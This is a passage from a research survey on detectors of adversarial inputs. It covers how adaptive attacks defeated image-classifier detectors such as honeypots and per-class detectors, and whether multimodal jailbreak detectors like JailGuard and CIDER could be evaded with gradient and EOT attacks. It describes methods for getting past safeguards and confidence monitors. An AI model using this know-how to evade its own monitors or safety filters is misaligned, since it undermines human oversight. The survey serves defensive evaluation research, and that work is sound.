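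Tramèr and colleagues wrote their own version of the attack, which always aimed the opening part of the recording at the beginning of the attacker's final phrase. Suppose that phrase is "turn off the alarm", and halfway through the search the full recording is transcribed as "turn of the arm". An attack that pushed the opening part towards "turn of" would be aiming at a mistake that the rest of the search was meant to correct. To handle the random cuts, they optimized for openings of 25%, 50% and 75% at the same time, and found that the attack also worked for lengths in between.

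The attack produced the chosen phrase and evaded the detector every time. The median distortion rose from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 sound levels. Cutting the recording at a random point therefore added little protection, even though the attack had considered only three cuts.

### Turning a Weakness into a Strength

In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Hu and colleagues introduced a detector with two checks that seem hard to pass together. The first adds Gaussian noise to an image and flags the image if the classifier's probabilities change too much. Researchers had already beaten a similar check with images that lay deep inside the wrong class. The second check, which is meant to catch those images, runs an attack on the input and flags the image if changing its label takes too many steps.

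To pass the detector, an image must be stable under random noise but close to the decision boundary in the direction an attack would take. Natural images usually meet both conditions, but Hu and colleagues assumed that adversarial images couldn't.

The defenders' own adaptive attack summed four loss terms: one to fool the classifier, one for the noise check and two for the step count. The step-count terms weren't differentiable, so the defenders used BPDA to approximate their gradients. Tramèr and colleagues thought an optimizer was unlikely to satisfy all four terms at once. They suspected that the classifier term dominated, since nothing adjusted the other three relative to each other.

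The published results also showed that, at one budget, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with the standard cross-entropy loss and over 32% with a margin loss. These success rates normally differ by a few percentage points. The gap was so large because the developers' PGD code didn't take the sign of the gradient or otherwise normalize it. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss can be below 0.00001 when the classifier is confident, so the attack barely changed the input. The detector used the same code to count steps, which may have made the second check less accurate too.

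Tramèr and colleagues avoided the four-part objective altogether. They ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD to make a high-confidence adversarial image $x'$, then looked along the straight line between it and the original:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x.$$

The attacker uses a binary search over $\alpha$ to find an image that passes both checks. At $\alpha=1$, the image is stable under noise but too far from the boundary, while an image near the original is close to the boundary but may be unstable. For example, if the image at $\alpha=0.5$ is too far from the boundary, the attacker tries 0.25. If noise changes the label there, the attacker tries 0.375. (The paper's instructions swap these two moves, though its explanation is clear.) If an image fails both checks, the attacker starts again from a new adversarial image.

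A simpler search over 1,000 evenly spaced points had sometimes failed because the right $\alpha$ was below 0.0001. The binary search reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, within the developers' perturbation budgets, and the detector caught none of the attacks. Adversarial images could therefore have the same combination of properties as natural ones, and the attackers could find such images without differentiating the detector.

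### A detector that kept some of its robustness

Yin and colleagues proposed a defence that Tramèr and colleagues initially expected to withstand adaptive attacks. It adversarially trains a separate detector for each class. In one version, an ordinary classifier assigns a label, and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the image.

The developers' adaptive attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. Only the detector for the predicted class matters, so if the classifier outputs "cat", fooling the "truck" detector wastes part of the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one target class at a time, fooled the classifier into predicting it, and then raised that class's detector score. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result.

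At a false positive rate of 5% and a budget of 8/255, this reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11%. For a second version, which classifies images using the detectors' scores, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. Doubling the number of steps and adding random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The defence is also simple and shows no sign of obfuscated gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues thought a much stronger attack unlikely. But 37% is still lower than the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieves without a detector.

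### Honeypots

The honeypot defence, by Shan and colleagues, trains a classifier to reliably make particular errors when an image contains certain small patterns. An attacker's optimizer tends to find these planted weaknesses first. The detector flags any image that activates the network in much the same way as the planted patterns do.

Shan and colleagues reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They claimed an AUC of 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attacks, which had 6.3 times the perturbation budget.

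Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, started with the usual weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's score, which reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini couldn't explain the difference. Alternating between the two objectives, with orthogonal steps on the classifier, reduced the AUC to 0.02 at the original budget of 8/255, and the detector caught no attacks at a false positive rate of 10%. Carlini finished two and a half hours after first opening the code and published a recording of the work.

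Keeping the planted patterns' activations secret didn't help either. An attacker can make ordinary adversarial examples and average their activations to estimate the secret ones. This works because the detector relies on ordinary attacks resembling the planted patterns.

The break was partial because Shan and colleagues added further layers and randomness before publication, and Carlini didn't test the new version. A year later, Bryniarski and colleagues broke a version that checked a random subset of the network's activations. The developers confirmed that the attack images evaded their detector. Each CIFAR-10 attack in that study took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

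### Why the developers' own tests missed these attacks

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for their thirteen attacks. They concluded that the defenses' developers had the right tools for testing them but used them badly. Some chose an attack objective that could improve without bringing the attack closer to success, as with the per-class detectors. Others combined so many terms in the objective that nobody could tell which one was failing. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler, which made mistakes easier to find.

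Several of the original papers also contained results that should have prompted a search for errors. The unlimited attack on Temporal Dependency often failed, and Hu and colleagues got very different results from two similar losses. Mixup Inference averages a classifier's outputs over blends of the input with other images. The adaptive attack on one version of it did about as well as an attack that ignored the defence, although knowing the defence should normally help an attacker.

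Incentives may be part of the reason. Developers want attacks on their detectors to fail, so when one does, they have little reason to suspect a bug in the attack. Someone trying to break the detector will keep looking for one.

Standard software can't fully replace adaptive attacks. AutoAttack, a widely used set of automated attacks, can't be applied directly to defences that detect adversarial examples. Its developers had run it on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied. On two of those four, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while the adaptive attacks succeeded completely.

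### Detectors since 2024

Newer papers usually acknowledge this history. *GraphRectify* (2026) and *Learning to Verify* (2026) both propose new detectors and warn that detectors can look reliable until an attacker targets them directly. The recent results below all come from the developers' own tests, the kind of evidence that proved unreliable in 2020.

*Towards Robust Vision Transformer via Masked Adaptive Ensemble* (2024) reports detection accuracy between 95.8% and 99.4% on CIFAR-10 under three adaptive attacks. The attacks used perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, at most half the usual 8/255. The paper also tested four older detectors, including Roth and colleagues', and in at least one comparison an older detector came within about two percentage points of the new one. This makes it hard to tell how much of the high accuracy comes from the new design and how much from weak attacks.

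Yun and colleagues report a more modest result for their layer-inconsistency detector. An adversarially trained classifier kept 55.88% accuracy under attack on its own and 83.08% when combined with the detector. The combined figure would have been 88.10% if the detector had caught attacks equally often whether or not they fooled the classifier, so the detector was somewhat worse at catching the attacks that did.

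*USAD* (2026) describes a white-box attack that maximizes the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic. The formula has no weight to balance the two terms, so one could dominate the other. Tramèr and colleagues suspected this problem in Hu and colleagues' test. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* proposes training the detector on adaptive attacks, including orthogonal PGD. This could help, but repeated retraining did not protect Hosseini and colleagues' detector from attacks aimed at its final version.

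*AdvQDet* (2024) instead detects the many similar queries that a black-box attacker sends while searching for an adversarial example. It reportedly stopped six adaptive attacks completely, after an average of three queries. This kind of detector can't catch an attacker who prepares the image using a copy of the model and submits it only once.

### How much the record proves

The table lists the main re-evaluations in this section chronologically. Where a cell has two figures without explanation, the first is for MNIST and the second for CIFAR-10.

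| Detector | Signal | Earlier result | Under adaptive attack | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial class (2017) | Extra class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% of zero-knowledge attacks | Evaded every time | 10% more distortion |
| Inner-layer network (2017) | Activations inside the classifier | Caught 99% of simple attacks | Evaded completely | 34% more distortion |
| Mean blur (2017) | Label after blurring | Undid 80% of zero-knowledge attacks | No protection | None |
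| Feature squeezing (2017) | Disagreement between simplified copies | 98.8% and 87.5% accuracy | Evaded every time | 3.4 and 2.8 times the distortion |
| Specialists+1 (2017) | Disagreement between classifiers | Low agreement on known attacks | Evaded every time | 81% more distortion |
| Three combined detectors (2017) | Any of three alarms | No earlier test as a group | Evaded every time | About 60% more distortion |
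| MagNet (2017) | Difference from a reconstruction | Claimed limited-knowledge robustness | Evaded 99% and 100% of the time | 37% and 50% more distortion |
| Temporal Dependency (2020) | Partial and full transcripts disagree | Developers' adaptive attacks often failed | Evaded every time | 12% more distortion |
| Weakness into a Strength (2020) | Stability under noise, steps to the boundary | Developers' attacks succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, depending on the loss | At most 1% accuracy, nothing detected | None beyond the original budget |
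| One detector per class (2020) | Score of the predicted class's detector | 30% and 55% robust accuracy, for two versions | 11% and 37% | None beyond the original budget |
| Honeypots, first version (2020) | Similarity to planted weaknesses | AUC of at least 0.97 | AUC of 0.02 | None beyond the original budget |

These detectors are not a random sample. Carlini and Wagner tested the earliest ones, and Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs for variety. Researchers who fail to break a detector may also be less likely to publish. Even if the thirteen defences tested in 2020 had been a random sample, thirteen failures would be statistically compatible with about a fifth of all such defences being sound. These results are better evidence that developers' own tests are unreliable than that every detector can be beaten.

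Most of the evidence also comes from a small group. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all six main re-evaluations, from the 2017 study of ten detectors to the 2021 orthogonal attack. However, two other groups, Sharma and Chen, and Hosseini and colleagues, independently defeated two of the same detectors, and many of the developers confirmed the attacks on their own work.

The distortions in the table are more informative than the success rates, because an attack allowed enough distortion will eventually succeed. The two largest increases came from consistency-based detectors. Feature squeezing roughly tripled the distortion, and the dropout detector multiplied it by five on CIFAR-10. Requiring the outputs to agree can therefore make an attack considerably harder. But these CIFAR-10 distortions, 0.6 and 1.1, are still invisible and well below the $L_2$ distortion of 1.7 that a typical $L_\infty$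 bound of 0.03 allows. Temporal Dependency and Hu and colleagues' detector also check for consistency, but evading them required almost no extra distortion.

The ideas behind these detectors may still be useful. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they attacked may improve robustness, but that a strong adaptive evaluation has to support the claim. Carlini and Wagner considered randomization the most promising direction among the ten detectors they tested. They thought it might detect adversarial examples reliably if someone could stop the examples from transferring between networks.

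## How do multimodal jailbreak detectors measure consistency, and what were they tested against?

A detector that protects an image classifier can compare class labels or probabilities. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so its detector has only written answers to compare. Two answers can mean the same thing in different words, or share most of their words but differ in an important way. The detector therefore needs a way to measure how much answers differ in meaning.

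Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed JailGuard, a detector for both text and images, in *JAILGUARD*, and published a journal version in 2025. It is designed to detect jailbreaks and hijacking attacks, in which an input carries hidden instructions that divert the model from its intended task. It is based on the assumption that attacks of every kind are more fragile than benign inputs, as Roth and colleagues assumed in "The Odds are Odd".

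### How JailGuard scores an input

JailGuard processes each input in seven steps:

1. Make $N$ altered copies of the input. The default is eight.
2. Send each copy to the model and collect the answers.
3. Turn each answer into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors.
4. Compute the cosine similarity $S_{i,j}$ of every pair of answers. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated.
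5. Rescale each row of similarities so that it adds up to one.
6. Compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between every two rows. It is zero if the rows are identical and grows as they differ.
7. Flag the input if any divergence reaches a threshold $\theta$, which is 0.025 for images and 0.02 for text.

Steps 5 and 6 use these formulas:

$$Q_i(k)=\frac{S_{i,k}}{\sum_{j} S_{i,j}},\qquad D_{i,j}=\sum_{k=1}^{N} Q_i(k)\,\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}.$$

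Each row $Q_i$ describes how answer $i$ relates to all the answers. Two similar answers relate to the others in much the same way, so their rows are similar. The detection statistic is the largest $D_{i,j}$.

Suppose there are only three copies. The attack works on the first two, and the model's answers to them have a similarity of 0.9. The model refuses on the third copy, and the refusal has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the other answers.

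| Answer | Similarity to answers 1, 2 and 3 | Rescaled row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.476, 0.429, 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.9, 1, 0.2 | 0.429, 0.476, 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 1 | 0.143, 0.143, 0.714 |

The divergence between the first two rows is 0.005. The measure isn't symmetric, so the divergence is 0.85 from the first row to the third and 1.11 from the third to the first. Either value is far above the 0.025 threshold, so JailGuard flags the input. If each pair of answers had a similarity of 0.98, every divergence would be about 0.0001 and the input would pass.

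JailGuard can flag an input because of a single odd answer. If seven of eight answers are identical, it flags the input when the eighth is less than about 0.72 similar to them. A majority vote would ignore that answer. In a test on text, Zhang and colleagues kept JailGuard's altered copies but replaced the divergence with a vote on whether the answers contained refusal phrases. The share of attacks caught fell from 86.1% to 41.8%.

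Divergence alone would miss an attack if the model refused every altered copy, because the answers would be very consistent. JailGuard therefore also flags any input for which every answer contains a refusal phrase, whatever the divergence. An attack can then pass only if the answers to all the copies are similar and at least one contains no refusal phrase.

### The image test

For images, JailGuard picks each alteration at random from rotation, blur and a reduction in the number of colours. Feature squeezing uses the last two as well. Zhang and colleagues tested this version on MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model from 2023, with 1,000 inputs:

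- 200 images with adversarial perturbations, optimized to make the model produce harmful text
- 200 typographic images, which show the sensitive words of a harmful request as writing in the picture, half of them on a blank background and half on a generated image
- 600 benign inputs

The evaluation used only attacks that had succeeded against the undefended model. The table compares JailGuard with two simpler defences. Self-reminder adds an instruction not to produce harmful content, and ECSO prompts the model itself to judge whether the content is harmful. The benign figures are derived from the paper's reported precision and recall.

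| Method | Attacks flagged | Benign inputs flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | 10.5% | 4.5% | 61.5% |
| ECSO | 34.0% | 4.8% | 70.7% |
| JailGuard, random greyscale only | 76.8% | 16.0% | 81.1% |
| JailGuard, default combination | 88.3% | 20.7% | 82.9% |

JailGuard caught far more attacks than either alternative but flagged about one benign input in five, roughly four times the rate in most tests of image-classifier detectors. This false alarm rate isn't visible in the accuracy figure, which combines both kinds of error. A detector that never flagged anything would have been 60% accurate on this set. The comparison with ECSO is also uneven, because a stricter threshold for JailGuard would have reduced both its false alarms and its detections.

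The test probably overstated how well the detector would work in practice, for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and the combination of alterations using 70% of their data, then reported results on all of it, so most of the test inputs had already been used to tune the detector. The benign inputs also came from the training data of MiniGPT-4 and a similar model, LLaVA. A model may respond more consistently to images it was trained on than to new ones, which would lower the false positive rate.

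The attacks also made the test easier for the detector. The 400 attack images were built only to get past MiniGPT-4's safety training, and the process did not reward images for giving the same result after rotation or blur. This is therefore a zero-knowledge test, and it supports the claim that these known attacks are fragile on MiniGPT-4.

Optimized perturbations and typographic images may be fragile for different reasons. An optimized perturbation depends on exact pixel values, which blur changes. A typographic image depends on the model reading the words, and rotating or blurring them may make them harder to read. Larger, clearer writing could make typographic images less fragile without any optimization.

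### Different attacks need different alterations

JailGuard's results on text show that the right alteration depends on the attack. The text data covers twelve types of attack on GPT-3.5, and the default combination of alterations caught more than 70% of the attacks for ten of those types. One type contributed only two prompts because the other 298 that the researchers generated had failed against the model.

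Many text jailbreaks wrap a harmful request in a long, repetitive story or role-play. Inserting stray punctuation barely changes these prompts, and it detected a smaller share of them than any other alteration. Translating the prompt into another language and back caught about 90% of one group of these jailbreaks. But translation also changes the meaning of ordinary questions, and it led JailGuard to flag about 21% of benign prompts. Replacing words with synonyms had the same problem and led JailGuard to flag 28%.

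Zhang and colleagues responded by combining alterations, and used an optimization tool to search for the best mixture. On text, the mixture was 86.1% accurate, compared with 84.7% for the best single alteration. On images, the default mixture caught 46 more attacks than greyscale alone but also raised 28 more false alarms.

### More copies catch more attacks and more benign inputs

On a sample of 200 image inputs, the share of attacks JailGuard caught rose from 60% with two copies to 100% with 32. On 1,000 text inputs, it rose from 66% to 100%. These figures suggest that a defender may be able to make JailGuard as sensitive as necessary by running more copies.

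For most kinds of alteration, however, accuracy peaked somewhere between 6 and 14 copies and then fell, because more copies also give a benign input more chances to produce an odd answer. In one benign example, the model was asked whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole. More than 70% of its answers used nearly the same sentence, but with enough copies it eventually gave the same facts in very different words. That produced a divergence of 0.11, more than five times the threshold for text.

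Extra copies improve JailGuard's detection because, with more answers, one is more likely to be very different. However, a single odd answer has to differ more to trigger the flag, because it makes up a smaller part of each row. With 32 copies, one odd answer among 31 identical ones triggers the flag only if its similarity falls below about 0.56, compared with 0.72 for eight copies.

Detection also takes more resources than it does for an image classifier. Eight copies of a text prompt use up to 4,000 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for), which cost about one US cent at GPT-3.5's prices. Running eight image copies at once increases MiniGPT-4's memory use by about a quarter.

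### Attacks that the model answers consistently

Zhang and colleagues found that most of the default combination's mistakes were on inputs that JailGuard would have classified correctly if it had applied just one of the combination's three alterations to every copy. If JailGuard always picked the right alteration, its accuracy on images would be 98.2%. This is an upper limit, because the detector would need to know in advance which alteration suits each input.

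In the second group, where the benign inputs were mostly open-ended requests such as asking for group chat names, every alteration failed. The model suggests different names each time even when the input isn't altered, and JailGuard can't distinguish this variation from the variation caused by an attack that sometimes fails.

The attacks in the second group mostly asked for something only mildly harmful. They were near the limit of what the model had learned to refuse, and the model tended to treat them as ordinary requests. Changing a few words didn't make it refuse, so its answers stayed consistent and the detector missed the attack. Other defences missed some of the same requests.

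These attacks are exceptions to the fragility assumption, and finding them required no optimization against JailGuard. They also show that the detector measures changes in the model's responses rather than harm itself. It can detect an attack when altering the input moves the model from complying to refusing, or from one kind of answer to another. If the model would comply with a plain version of the request, altering the input may not cause such a change.

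### The one adaptive test

The JailGuard paper includes one adaptive test, which uses 200 text prompts and covers two "targeted" alterations. These alterations find the sentences with the most frequently repeated words and disturb those sentences five times as heavily as the rest of the prompt. Such repetition is common in role-play jailbreaks and rare in benign prompts. The simulated attacker knows how the sentences are chosen and adds harmless text to draw the heavy disturbance away from the attack.

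| Alteration | Original attacks caught | Adapted attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted replacement | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Targeted insertion | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Random replacement | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| Random insertion | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The drops range from 1.5 percentage points (three prompts) to six points (12 prompts). Zhang and colleagues conclude that JailGuard can withstand adaptive attacks, because even a misdirected alteration randomly disturbs the rest of the prompt.

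The test supports only the claim that fooling the sentence selection gains the attacker little. The attacker never tries to make the eight answers agree and doesn't use the divergence to create the adapted prompts. Carlini and Wagner's perfect-knowledge test would have required the attacker to do both. The reported test also covers four single alterations but not the default combination.

The JailGuard paper doesn't report an adaptive test on images, where gradients would make an adaptive attack easier to build. It argues that attackers will struggle because they cannot know which characters the detector will alter. Developers of randomized image defences made the same argument before expectation over transformation (EOT) defeated several of those defences.

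### Re-tests on other models

Other researchers have since run JailGuard on newer models, again using existing attacks. *MMJ-Bench* (2024), a comparison of attacks and defences for vision-language models, found JailGuard the least effective of the defences it tested. The suggested reason is that JailGuard relies on the model's own safety training, and if that training is weak, the model may comply with every altered copy.

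*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested JailGuard on two open models with a balanced mixture of attacks and benign inputs, some of them text only. The table shows the results alongside those from the original image test.

| Model | Attacks flagged | Benign inputs flagged | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (original test) | 88.3% | 20.7% | 82.9% | not reported |
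| LLaVA-v1.6 | 86.0% | 35.3% | 76.2% | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.1% | 51.9% | 56.1% | 0.44 |

The AUC below 0.5 on Qwen2.5-VL means that attacks tended to produce less divergence than benign inputs, the opposite of what JailGuard assumes. The paper gives several causes for the errors, including attacks that succeeded on every altered copy. In one example, the model helpfully answered every version of a question about judging personality from people's faces.

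Another attack made the model give a long refusal and then comply on one copy of the input, while on another copy it only refused. The two answers shared so many words that their averaged vectors were similar, so the divergence stayed low. This failure comes from how JailGuard represents answers, since the answers did differ in whether the model complied.

False alarms were common on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people. Rotating a photograph sometimes changed the model's answer. In another case, the model read a blurry code differently each time. The fragility assumption includes the claim that answers to benign inputs stay consistent, which failed here because the model was already uncertain of the answer.

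These results may understate how well JailGuard detects attacks. The paper says its JailGuard configuration may not be the best one, and it kept the original thresholds, although Zhang and colleagues recommend tuning them for each model. Its description of the reimplemented detector also omits the rule that flags unanimous refusals. If the code omitted it too, the re-test counted some attacks as missed that the original JailGuard would have flagged. The original test used only attacks that had worked, but the re-test included some that the models consistently refused, and missing those does no harm.

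Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) provide a third comparison in *OmniSafeBench-MM*. Four of them also worked on JailGuard, so it isn't an independent check, but it shows how the results vary with the type of attack. The team ran four published attacks on GPT-4o and measured how often each one obtained a harmful and reasonably detailed answer. CIDER, another detector, compares images with text.

| Attack | How it hides the request | No defence | With JailGuard | With CIDER |
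|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-DJ | Among distracting images | 23.0% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| FigStep | As writing in an image | 9.7% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| MML | In encoded form | 56.6% | 56.1% | 55.5% |
| HIMRD | Split between image and text | 12.9% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

JailGuard stopped 86% of the successful CS-DJ attacks, but only 6% of those using FigStep and 1% of those using MML. The FigStep result is surprising because half the attack images in JailGuard's original test were also typographic. GPT-4o may read altered text more reliably than MiniGPT-4, which would make the attack harder to disrupt, but Jia and colleagues don't test this explanation.

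QGuard, a separate model that vets each request, stopped some of the attacks that JailGuard missed. It reduced MML's success rate to 0.1% but barely affected CS-DJ. The comparison doesn't include false positive rates for any of these defences, so a low attack success rate could partly reflect a detector that blocks too much.

A more capable model sometimes helps JailGuard instead of making it worse. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to answer the altered copies of 100 text attacks, detection improved by 2 to 13 percentage points, depending on the alteration. The effect seems to depend on whether the model uses its greater ability to recognize a disguised request or to carry it out.

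### Comparing an image with its text

CIDER checks consistency without generating answers. *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) introduced it to detect optimized images, in which an attacker adds noise that makes the model comply with a harmful request. The noise carries some of the meaning of harmful text, so the image becomes more similar to the request than it looks. Removing the noise should reduce that similarity.

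CIDER represents the request and the image as vectors, using an encoder that places images and text in the same space. It then cleans the image with a diffusion model for 350 steps and computes a new image vector every 50 steps. If $t$ is the text vector and $v$ and $v'$ are the image vectors before and after cleaning, it calculates

$$\delta=\cos(t,v')-\cos(t,v)$$

for each cleaned version, and flags the input if the lowest $\delta$ is below a threshold. Suppose cleaning lowers an attacked image's similarity to the request from 0.30 to 0.22, and a clean image's from 0.25 to 0.24. The values of $\delta$ are −0.08 and −0.01, and any threshold between them separates the two.

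CIDER is similar to feature squeezing, but its transformation is cleaning the image, and it compares an encoder's similarity scores instead of a classifier's probabilities. Unlike JailGuard, it doesn't need the protected model to write eight answers, which saves computation. Of the defences tested in *MMJ-Bench*, CIDER did best against optimized images, the attacks it was built to detect.

*Blind, Not Weak* (July 2026) tested CIDER on a different family of attacks, in which the attacker encodes a request and displays it as an image. These images contain no optimized noise for the cleaning to remove, so they lack the trace CIDER detects. Its AUC was 0.515, almost exactly chance, even though the attackers hadn't adapted to it.

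The paper also shows that a detector can block attacks without making anyone safer. At some thresholds, CIDER stopped up to 9% of the attack inputs. But the test used several attacks and counted a harmful behaviour as achieved if any of them produced it. By that measure CIDER prevented no harmful behaviours, because at least one other attack still worked for each of them. It also reduced usefulness on benign inputs by up to ten percentage points. Most of these papers report a separate detection rate for each attack, which would have made CIDER look slightly helpful.

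### Regenerating the image from its caption

*MirrorCheck* (2024) is designed to detect adversarial images that make a vision-language model describe something that isn't there. It prompts the model for a caption, gives the caption to an image generator, and compares the generated picture with the original. If an attacked photograph of a dog produces the caption "a bowl of fruit", the generator draws fruit, and the two pictures don't match. Because MirrorCheck compares the input with a reconstruction, as MagNet did, it is related to consistency-based detectors but doesn't strictly fit the definition.

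Its adaptive tests go further than JailGuard's. One combines BPDA with EOT. The other trains a small network to connect the vision-language model to the image generator, so gradients can flow through the whole system. The attacker then looks for an image that matches both the false caption and the picture generated from it.

That second objective resembles the logit matching that defeated Roth and colleagues' detector, because it includes the property the detector measures. *MirrorCheck* also varies how much the attacker knows about the encoders that compare the two pictures; keeping similar details secret didn't protect MagNet.

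### Detectors that use other signals

Some newer detectors don't use altered copies of the input, mainly to save time. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to turn a written content policy into a list of unsafe concepts. The detector scores how strongly an input's text and image relate to each concept. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce the pattern of these scores for safe inputs. If it reproduces a new input's scores badly, the detector treats that input as a possible jailbreak. The detector also updates its list of concepts as new inputs arrive.

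JailDAM is trained without harmful examples, so it can mistake any unfamiliar input for an attack. The 2025 re-test that included JailGuard added unfamiliar benign inputs, such as questions about medical images. JailDAM still caught 95% of attacks, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95% to 57%. JailGuard had a related problem with the VizWiz photographs, although the two detectors measure different things.

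*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* proposes a method, representational contrastive scoring, that uses the model's internal activations just before the first word of the answer. It compares their distance from known benign inputs with their distance from known attacks. To test how well the method generalizes, the paper trains it on two families of attack from one dataset and tests it on a third. On LLaVA-v1.6, one version flagged 97% of attacks and 15% of benign inputs, with an AUC of 0.99.

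Holding out a type of attack is a harder test than reusing the training attacks, but the held-out attacks still weren't designed to evade the detector. The method's accuracy on jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation was only 11% when it had no examples of them, and much higher with five to ten examples. The paper acknowledges that attackers might study the method and adapt. The kernel-density detector that Carlini and Wagner evaded also relied on distances between hidden activations.

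| Detector | Consistency-based? | Signal | Attacks tested | What those attackers knew | Adaptive test among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | Yes | Divergence between answers to altered copies | Optimized and typographic images, twelve types of text attack, later benchmarks | Nothing about the detector, except in one text test | Text only: detection fell by 1.5 to 6 points |
| CIDER | Yes, using an encoder's outputs | Change in image-text similarity after cleaning | Optimized images, encoded requests shown as images, other benchmark attacks | Nothing about the detector | None |
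| MirrorCheck | Closely related | Match between an image and one generated from its caption | Images that force a false caption | Varying amounts about the encoders | BPDA with EOT, and an attack on the caption and the match together |
| JailDAM | No | Unusual relation to a list of unsafe concepts | Benchmark jailbreaks | Nothing about the detector | None |
| Representational contrastive scoring | No | Distance from benign and malicious activations | Benchmark jailbreaks, including a held-out type | Nothing about the detector | None |

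## Do the results on image classifiers carry over to jailbreak detectors?

The results probably carry over when the attacker has the model's gradients, but nobody seems to have published the test that would settle the question. In that test, an attacker would optimize an image until a vision-language model gave much the same harmful answer to every altered copy of it, then submit that image to a detector such as JailGuard. The closest evidence comes from attacks on other safeguards.

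Jailbreak detectors differ from image-classifier detectors in several ways, some of which make it harder to find an input that evades detection. But a difference is a barrier only if it means that no such input exists, or that finding one takes more resources than any realistic attacker has.

### Why the results might carry over

Jailbreak detectors also assume that adversarial inputs are fragile, meaning that small changes stop them from working. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied jailbreaks that add an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in the string could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%. Their defence, also called SmoothLLM, alters several copies of each prompt, checks whether most of the answers are jailbroken, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. But the attacks had been optimized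 only to work exactly as written, so the result doesn't show whether attacks optimized to survive the changes would also fail. Low-confidence adversarial images were also fragile under blur until Carlini and Wagner optimized them to survive it.

Images are continuous inputs for any model, and an attacker can compute gradients through open vision-language models. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) used those gradients to attack confidence scores, which a system might use to decide whether to trust an answer. They tried to lower the score on correct answers and raise it on wrong ones. The attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255 and had to leave the model's entire written answer identical. They tested seven kinds of score on four models and three sets of questions, and in 83 of the 84 combinations the attack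 made the score worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong.

That attacker knew which answers were correct, but one who had to guess still pushed the two scores tested in that setting below chance. An optimizer can therefore control a whole generated answer and a monitor's output at the same time. A jailbreak is harder in one respect, because it has to change the model's answer instead of preserving it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also didn't attack scores that, like JailGuard's, compare several answers.

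JailGuard's alterations are also public, so an attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT) even if the detector draws new ones for each input. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* lists eight kinds of alteration for text and ten for images in its version of the detector.

### Two tests of EOT on vision-language models

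Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried to protect a confidence score with randomized smoothing, which combines a model's outputs over noisy copies of an image. The table shows the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model and questions | Noise level | No attack | Attack that ignores the smoothing | EOT attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
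| LLaVA, GQA | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| LLaVA, GQA | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| LLaVA, POPE | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA, POPE | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| InternVL, GQA | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.18 |

At the higher noise level, smoothing seemed to undo nearly all the damage from the attack that ignored it. EOT removed that protection in every case, as it did for several randomized image classifiers. The test covers only two of the four models and one kind of score.

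In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result. Their defence, SmoothVLM, masks random pixels in several copies of an image and takes a majority vote on whether the answers do what the attacker wants. They tested it on adversarial patches, small regions the attacker can fill with any pixels. On LLaVA-1.5, masking enough of the patch reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to about 5%, and patches optimized with EOT rarely succeeded either. Sun and colleagues suggest that text generation makes the attack harder because the attacker has to control a long sequence of words instead of a single label.

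This explanation doesn't fit one of their two attacks, which never optimizes the text. That attack tries to make the model's internal representation of the image match that of a target image, and the optimizer struggled to get close enough when the masking was random. That could mean no suitable patch exists, or only that the search was too weak. The other attack does optimize text. Sun and colleagues argue that EOT would take at least ten times the usual half hour and call this intractable, but many attackers could run one processor for five hours.

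They also acknowledge that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to small changes spread across the whole image. Both JailGuard's optimized test images and the attack on confidence scores used such changes. SmoothVLM's success against patches is therefore weak evidence that JailGuard would withstand EOT.

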